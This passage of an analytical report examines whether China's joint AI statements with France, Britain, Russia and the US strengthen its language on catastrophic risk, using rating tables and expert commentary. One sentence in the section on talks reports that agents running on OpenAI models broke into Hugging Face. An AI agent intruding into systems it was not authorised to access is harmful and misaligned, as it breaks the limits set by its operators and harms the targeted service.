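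Chairing the group gives Zambia influence over who gets training and equipment. It doesn't commit Zambia to a position on frontier risk, and China hasn't needed it to take one. Beijing offers developing countries workshops, software and training places, and they would have little reason to use their negotiating time with China on loss of control when they could ask for more of this support.

Some developing countries have shown interest in AI safety. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya was also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. If one of these governments wanted the word "catastrophic" in a statement with Beijing, it could point out that both sides had already accepted it in the declaration.

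Even when such a statement mentions a danger, the wording may come entirely from China, since the two governments could have copied a line on human control, terrorist misuse or testing from China's 2023 initiative.

### Partners closer to the frontier-safety agenda

The European Union, Germany, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Australia and Switzerland also signed the Bletchley Declaration, and all but Germany and Switzerland were founding members of the network of safety institutes. These founding members have staff who could draft a precise sentence on biological misuse or on testing before release. Russia had shown no wish to do so.

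These partners could get the Bletchley sentence or the Chinese sentence on human control into a joint text without conceding much diplomatically. A joint text would be much better evidence that a partner had changed anything if it named a harm that neither sentence mentions, or included a duty to warn the other government about a dangerous model.

### Which Chinese words travel

Phrases about AI's benefits spread most easily. Some version of "AI for good" appears in the French declaration, the Lima readout, Beijing's account of its dialogue with Britain and the 2025 statement with Russia, where 向善普惠 adds the idea of benefit for all. Governments can agree that AI should do good without giving anything up, and the UN also uses the phrase, so its spread is not due to China alone.

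China's partners accept its language on sovereignty less readily. France accepted it with a reference to "fundamental rights" attached, and Russia accepted it together with obedience to each country's laws. China's complaint about monopolies and coercive measures appears almost unchanged in its 2024 joint statement with Russia, but it appears in the UN resolution of July 2024 only as a request for a "non-discriminatory" business environment. Partners less aligned with the United States accept more of China's original wording.

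Support for China's AI projects follows a similar pattern. Russia has welcomed an initiative, a plan and a proposed organisation. Britain welcomed only the contribution of the World AI Conference, the United States co-sponsored one UN resolution, and France endorsed none of China's AI initiatives by name. Beijing can cite such endorsements at the UN as evidence that its approach has international backing, and they don't require the partner to do anything.

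Serbia is an example from outside AI. On 8 May 2024, straight after Xi's visit to France, he and President Aleksandar Vučić signed a text that Serbia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement of the President of the Republic of Serbia* (2024). Its title refers to the two countries building a "community with a shared future in the new era". "Community with a shared future" and "new era" are both Xi's phrases, and Serbia's foreign ministry used them in a document addressed to its own citizens.

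The 2023 sentence that AI should always remain under human control is missing from China's texts with France and Britain and from the AI passages it agreed with Russia. With the United States, it appears only in Chinese accounts of what Xi said. This is odd, since China wrote the sentence itself. Perhaps Chinese diplomats put more effort into promoting initiatives by name than into getting particular safety sentences copied. A partner that cares about loss of control can ask for the sentence without endorsing the initiative it comes from.

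## Does negotiating with a partner strengthen China's catastrophic-risk language?

Judging by the published texts, negotiating with a partner usually doesn't strengthen China's catastrophic-risk language. China has twice accepted a stronger warning than it had given alone, first at Bletchley with 28 other signatories and then in Lima, where Xi and Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording it agreed with France, Britain and Russia was no stronger than what it had said alone, and often weaker. Partners have had more success getting Beijing to hold talks on AI. But there are few texts, and partners seem rarely to have asked for a stronger warning.

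### Four explanations

Partner pull is the idea that negotiating with a particular government leads China to use stronger wording than it uses alone. If so, its joint statements with governments concerned about catastrophic risk should contain stronger language on that risk than anything China had published by the same date, while its statements with Russia, which has shown no such concern, should not.

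Influence could also run the other way, with partners adopting China's wording. If so, the joint texts should contain many phrases from China's 2023 initiative, and their warnings should be no stronger than the initiative's.

A common trend could explain stronger language without any influence from the partner. More capable models and real incidents would alarm every government, so China's joint and unilateral texts would both strengthen over the same years.

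The last explanation, shared danger, is that governments agree on strong wording only when both fear a particular event, such as a machine starting a nuclear war. If that is right, their joint statements would contain a few strong sentences on a few subjects and vague language everywhere else.

More than one can be true. Two governments may fear the same event and still write nothing about it until one of them asks.

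### The texts by date

The table covers joint texts, as well as meetings where at least one government published an account of what the two sides agreed on AI. It gives both ratings where the sides' accounts differ. The last column shows the strongest warning China had given an international audience by the date of each text or meeting. Until late November 2025 this was the 2023 sentence on human control, and since then it has been the arms control white paper's line on AI and dual-use chemicals.

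| Date | Partner and text | Strongest wording on AI risk | Risk | Commitment | China alone by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 29 signatories | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | R3 | C2 | Human control, R2 |
| Nov 2023 | US, Woodside, separate accounts | "Risks of advanced AI systems" (US) | US R1, China R0 | C2 | Human control, R2 |
| May 2024 | France, joint declaration | "Potential and existing risks"; cyber threats | R2, low end | C2 | Human control, R2 |
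| May 2024 | US, Geneva, separate accounts | Misuse (US); risks (China) | US R2, China R1 | C2 | Human control, R2 |
| May 2024 | Russia, joint statement | Cybersecurity risks related to AI | R2, low end | C2 | Human control, R2 |
| Nov 2024 | US, Lima, separate accounts | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | R3, narrowly | C1 | Human control, R2 |
| Jan 2025 | UK, Economic and Financial Dialogue | "The risks of AI" | R1 | C2 | Human control, R2 |
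| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement, about 60 signatories | Harm to information integrity | R2, low end | C2 | Human control, R2 |
| May 2025 | Russia, main joint statement | None | R0 | C2 | Human control, R2 |
| May 2025 | Russia, statement on strategic stability | None | R0 | C2 | Human control, R2 |
| May 2025 | UK, AI dialogue, Chinese account | "Opportunities and challenges" | R1 | C2 | Human control, R2 |
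| Nov 2025 | UK, Joint Commission on science | None | R0 | C0 | Human control, R2 |
| Dec 2025 | France, statement on global governance | None | R0 | C0 | Dual-use chemicals, R3 narrowly |
| May 2026 | US, Beijing, separate accounts | Powerful models reaching non-state actors (US, orally) | US R2, China R0 | C2 | Dual-use chemicals, R3 narrowly |
| May 2026 | Russia, joint statement | "Potential risks and challenges" | R1 | C2 | Dual-use chemicals, R3 narrowly |
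| Sept 2026 | US, Washington, separate lists | "Risks and benefits"; AI incidents | R1 | C2 | Dual-use chemicals, R3 narrowly |
| Nov 2026 | US, Shenzhen, separate accounts | Human control (China); humans in major military operations (US, orally) | R2 | US C1, China C2 | Dual-use chemicals, R3 narrowly |
| Nov 2026 | US and Russia, three-way declaration | None | R0 | C0 | Dual-use chemicals, R3 narrowly |

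Even if one uses the stronger account wherever the two sides' accounts differ, only Bletchley and Lima rate above what China had said on its own. Of the other sixteen entries, which include all eight bilateral joint statements, four rate the same and twelve rate lower.

The joint texts don't get stronger over time either. France's went from R2 to R0, and Russia's from R2 to R0 and back to R1. China's own language did strengthen, so only one of the two columns fits a common trend. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, connected the second version of the standards committee's framework to fast breakthroughs in the technology. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point about Chinese policy in general in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview published as the May 2026 summit began. He attributed the change largely to the development of AI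 itself, and partly to groups inside China that had brought the issue to the leadership's attention. His explanation doesn't mention foreign negotiators.

### Pairs of texts from the same period

France offers the clearest comparison because China published its own texts in October 2023 and July 2024, before and after the joint declaration of May 2024. China's wording on control was strongest in October, when it called for AI to always remain under human control. The May declaration omits that sentence, and July's Shanghai Declaration has only a phrase about human decision-making and supervision. If France had pulled Beijing towards stronger language, the May declaration should have been stronger than both Chinese texts, but it was weaker than the October one. French objections are also unlikely to explain the weaker wording, because it stayed weak in July without France.

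France influenced China's wording on some of its own priorities, such as authors' rights and the visibility of content in smaller languages. Catastrophic risk was not a French priority. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment observed that France had "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control in favour of its own vision of openness and innovation, which seemed partly designed to oppose the American and British emphasis on security. The French case suggests that partners can get wording on what they care about, but it is little evidence of what happens when a partner presses China on catastrophic risk.

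Britain's paragraph of January 2025 came after the capacity-building plan of September 2024 (R1) and before the action plan of July 2025 (R2). Its phrase "the risks of AI" is about as strong as the language in the first plan and weaker than that in the second. Britain arguably matched China's latest text, but this was a small achievement because that text was about training courses, and China had published the stronger sentence on human control in 2023 and had not withdrawn it.

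The affirmation with Biden in Lima is the best evidence that negotiating with a partner strengthens China's language, because its wording was stronger than that of China's own texts before and after. China's 2023 initiative called for prudence with military AI but, unlike the Lima affirmation, did not mention nuclear weapons. A year after Lima, China's white paper called for weapon systems in general to stay under human control, but its nuclear section did not mention risks from AI, according to AI Safety in China.

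The Washington lists of September 2026 show that a reluctant partner can keep the agreed wording weaker than what Beijing is already saying. In July, Xi had spoken of preventing loss of control. On 10 September, a headline in AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. The standards committee's third framework followed four days later. The lists, published less than two weeks after that, mention only "risks and benefits". Trump didn't want more. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" and complained that "they want to stop our progress", apparently meaning the Chinese.

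### Britain and France against Russia

In May 2024 Xi signed texts with Macron and Putin within ten days of each other. Both rate at the low end of R2, largely because of similar clauses on cyber threats. The French text was a ten-point declaration on AI, while the Russian one had only a short passage on AI in a long communiqué, so France had more room for a warning but didn't use it.

A year later, the Chinese account of the AI dialogue with Britain rated R1, while the Moscow statements with Russia rated R0. The British text rated higher only because it included the word "challenges", and Beijing wrote that text alone. The order reversed in the next pair, with France's statement of December 2025 rated R0 and Russia's of May 2026 rated R1. The partner's interest in AI safety doesn't consistently predict the rating.

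There are no bilateral texts with developing countries to compare, only the UN resolution of July 2024, which China led and which rates R1. The American-led resolution of March, which China later co-sponsored, rates R2. The partners' influence could explain the difference, but so could the subject of the July resolution, which was help with technology. Neither resolution has stronger catastrophic-risk language than China's own initiative.

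The United States is the most useful partner to study because its position changed so much. In the ChinaTalk interview, Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, recalled that the Biden administration pushed hard to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda. Beijing first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls. He said it later agreed because the world expected the two powers to lead and there was little downside. The subject reached the presidents, "whether we wore them down or won them over". Gewirtz has some reason to credit his own team's persistence, though he acknowledges that the lack of downside may explain Beijing's agreement.

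The Trump administration at first mocked AI safety. In autumn 2025 Xi told Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, according to AI Safety in China, but no warning resulted. Gewirtz thought that Anthropic's Mythos model, whose capabilities alarmed officials in spring 2026, had made Washington take the danger more seriously. Sheehan thought the American side had again raised the topic, though he said this was not based on inside information. At least in public, the roles had reversed by the November meeting in Shenzhen, which Euronews covered under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

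The strongest US-China text is about nuclear weapons because both governments have planned for nuclear war for decades and neither wants a machine to start one. But Russia and China share that fear, and their statement on strategic stability has no such sentence, so a common fear isn't enough to produce the wording. One government probably also has to ask for it.

Sheehan offered a related idea, which he called "half-baked", about why Beijing has been slower than Washington to worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He said Americans see themselves as targets of foreign terrorism, while the Chinese government associates terrorism with a domestic ethnic group and mostly fears the United States. Gewirtz disagreed. He could think of no regime more inclined to plan for the worst case, and thought Beijing had assumed that AI added little to existing weapons, an assumption that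 may be changing. China's 2023 initiative also counts against Sheehan's idea, because it calls for joint action against terrorists who misuse AI. If Sheehan is even partly right, though, bioterrorism is a hard subject for a partner to lead with.

### Do partners' words come back?

If negotiation changed China's position, rather than only securing its signature, some phrase first agreed with a partner should later appear in texts China writes alone. There is no clear example of this for catastrophic risk.

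The word "catastrophic" has not appeared in China's diplomatic texts since Bletchley. In November 2025, two years later, Beijing resubmitted its 2023 initiative to the UN with the same opening line about risks that are hard to foresee (Government of China, *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme*, 2025). Judging by the summary of the white paper, the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons has not reappeared either.

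The word "trustworthy" (可信) in the May 2024 declaration with France is weak evidence that negotiating with a partner strengthens China's catastrophic-risk language. China used the English word in its UN resolution two months later, and the standards committee made "trusted application" (可信应用) a principle in 2025. But the word was already in an American-drafted UN resolution by the time of the declaration, engineers everywhere use it, and it doesn't name a danger.

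Beijing can evidently adopt American wording when it wants to, and it has done so more clearly on trade. In May, only Washington used the phrase "fairness and reciprocity". China's list of September 2026 included it, and about six months after May, Xi himself said in Shenzhen that cooperation on drugs, migration and fraud could deepen "based on respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times.

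Ideas about AI safety may also have come back to China more slowly, through scientists and former officials. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association. They found that a small group of Chinese scientists was worried about AI safety as early as the late 2010s. Taking part in Bletchley and signing an international statement on extinction risk then "legitimized" the subject as a possible policy priority, secondary to economic growth. Tsinghua CISS records Fu Ying, a leading figure in the association, saying in Paris that China had followed the development of other countries' safety institutes.

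That is foreign influence, but it came mostly from a multilateral summit and personal contacts, and it led to an institution rather than wording in a joint statement. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, the association doesn't appear to test frontier models itself.

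The initiative used here as the baseline for China's unilateral position may already reflect foreign influence. China published it, with its sentence on human control, in October 2023, while the British draft for Bletchley was circulating, and may have written it partly with the summit in mind. If so, the comparison understates how much the prospect of negotiation can affect China's language. No public evidence settles this.

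### Talks are easier to get than warnings

Partners have had more success getting commitments from China than strengthening its risk language, because a dialogue needs a second party. Britain got a channel and a meeting of officials, and Russia got regular consultations and a working group. The United States got a dialogue that met once and, two years later, a second dialogue with an incident channel.

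China's own texts reach C3, higher than any of these, but only through training places and weather software. Apart from capacity building, China on its own has gone no further than declaring itself ready to talk (C2). Its partners have turned some of that readiness into meetings, but none has obtained a restraint. In Lima the presidents affirmed a need, and in Washington their governments agreed to set up a channel without saying what either must report.

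Concern about catastrophic risk doesn't explain which partners got the most from China. Russia did better than France, which had a separate declaration on AI but got no regular meetings. The incident channel with the United States is the only arrangement specifically for AI going wrong. The common trend and shared danger explain this channel better than American influence does, since it came two months after agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The channel also suited Beijing, which had called in July 2025 for governments to share information about threats. Bessent said in November that the new dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries' systems, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Both militaries would want that regardless of their views on superintelligence.

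No partner has yet obtained both a strong warning and a strong commitment in one text. The strongest bilateral warning, in Lima, came with the weaker commitment (C1), while the incident channel, the most practical arrangement, came with a weak warning (R1).

### What if the ratings are wrong?

Several of the ratings are close calls, and another reader might move them by one level.

| Disputed rating | Moved to | What changes |
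|---|---|---|
| Lima, R3 | R2 | No bilateral text or meeting exceeds China's own level |
| Bletchley, R3 | R2 | Lima is the only stronger case |
| China's white paper on AI and chemicals, R3 | R2 | Shenzhen, and Bessent's account of Beijing, draw level with China alone; the other entries since December 2025 are still weaker |
| Russia, May 2024, R2 | R1 | France is ahead of Russia in the same month |
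| France, May 2024, R2 | R1 | France falls below both China alone and Russia |
| France, May 2024, R2 | R3 | The declaration exceeds China's own level |
| China's sentence on human control, R2 | R1 | Nothing, because the initiative's line on terrorists is also R2 |

Only one of these changes, rating the French declaration R3, would do much to support partner pull. It would require treating the declaration's welcome of the Bletchley Declaration as repeating Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm, which seems too generous. But someone who accepts that reading and also lowers Russia to R1 could reasonably argue that France got stronger language from Beijing than Russia did. Lowering both Lima and Bletchley would leave no example of partner pull on the scale.

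Translation affects the tone of the statements more than their risk ratings. *Anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", but neither word names a danger, so the choice can't move a text from R1 to R2. The two translations of the 2026 Russian text differ in using "hegemonic" or "dominant", but this wording concerns American power and doesn't affect the risk rating either.

The small number of texts is a bigger problem. The eighteen entries are a weaker sample than they appear because, apart from the two multilateral texts, eleven involve the US, Russia or both, some were negotiated in the same week, and the same Chinese ministry was probably involved in most. A single statement with Singapore or Germany that named a harm China had never mentioned would be stronger evidence than several of the rows above.

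### Partners who didn't ask

Because the drafts are secret, one approach is to look only at cases where a partner is known to have wanted stronger wording or a safety measure. There are at least four. Britain's draft for Bletchley included the word "catastrophic", and China signed a version that kept it. The State Department asked for human control over nuclear decisions, and China agreed six months later. Bessent wanted the 2026 talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but Beijing's announcement didn't mention this. Cooper asked for global standards on AI safety in June 2026, but the Chinese readouts omitted her request.

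Two of the four known requests succeeded, which is a better record than the table suggests. It probably overstates how often requests succeed, because governments like to publicise their successes and a refusal in a closed meeting may never become public. The two unsuccessful requests are recent and might still lead to something. But on this evidence, Beijing has accepted strong language when a partner clearly asked for it and the subject suited both. Nobody is known to have asked for a bilateral sentence on loss of control over frontier AI, so a partner's ability to secure one is largely untested.

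### What analysts think diplomacy can change

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" on export controls could change its calculations. The 2024 Geneva meeting supports him to some extent. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted.

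Lima complicates his argument without refuting it. Xi accepted the nuclear sentence while the chip restrictions his officials had complained about were still in place. McGuire could credit the pressure and Gewirtz could credit the persistence, and a single case can't show which of them is right. The same goes for Shenzhen, where the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI days after Washington tightened its chip rules. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop the "spiral" of new export controls, which would give Xi a reason to be agreeable. But he had used much the same words on human control in July, before those rules existed.

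*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), published by an AI governance group at Oxford, starts from agreement rather than pressure. It compares more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find common ground, leaving out topics that were too sensitive. It recommends, among other things, official talks on testing models for dangerous capabilities and on keeping them from non-state actors. This approach assumes that negotiators mostly write down what both sides already think, which fits the table fairly well. The paper also describes the Lima affirmation as an agreement to limit the integration of AI into nuclear control systems, but the presidents affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

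Chinese participants tend to describe joint texts as agreement between equals. Zeng Yi said the declaration with France showed that the two countries were aligned, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan warned that China would not be "folded passively" into American frameworks. A Chinese official persuaded by a foreign partner would have good reason to present the view as China's own, so the lack of any Chinese account of such persuasion is weak evidence that it never happened.

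Singer and colleagues see more change, coming through experts rather than communiqués. Geopolitechs doubts that route, saying that much of China's academic debate seems to have limited influence on what the government does. The two views are closer than they look, because the loss-of-control language first appeared in a standards committee's non-binding guidance, where a regulator might well let experts write what it isn't ready to put into law.

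In Europe, Arcesati's doubts about what China's leaders mean by human control suggest a more basic difficulty, which is that a partner could get the wording it wanted into a joint text and wrongly believe that China agreed with its meaning.

Sheehan's account leaves the most room for negotiation to matter. Around September 2025, people involved in the second framework told him the safety issues were on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about them. Undecided officials should be easier to influence than officials defending a settled position. Still, he expected little from the presidents and recommended working-level talks on how to test models for dangerous abilities. He said Chinese companies do far less of this testing than American ones, partly because they spend so much effort complying with their government's other rules. Sharing test methods is risky because learning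 how to test for an ability can also help someone build it. People in the field disagree about how much can safely be shared, though Sheehan thought fairly general information could be.
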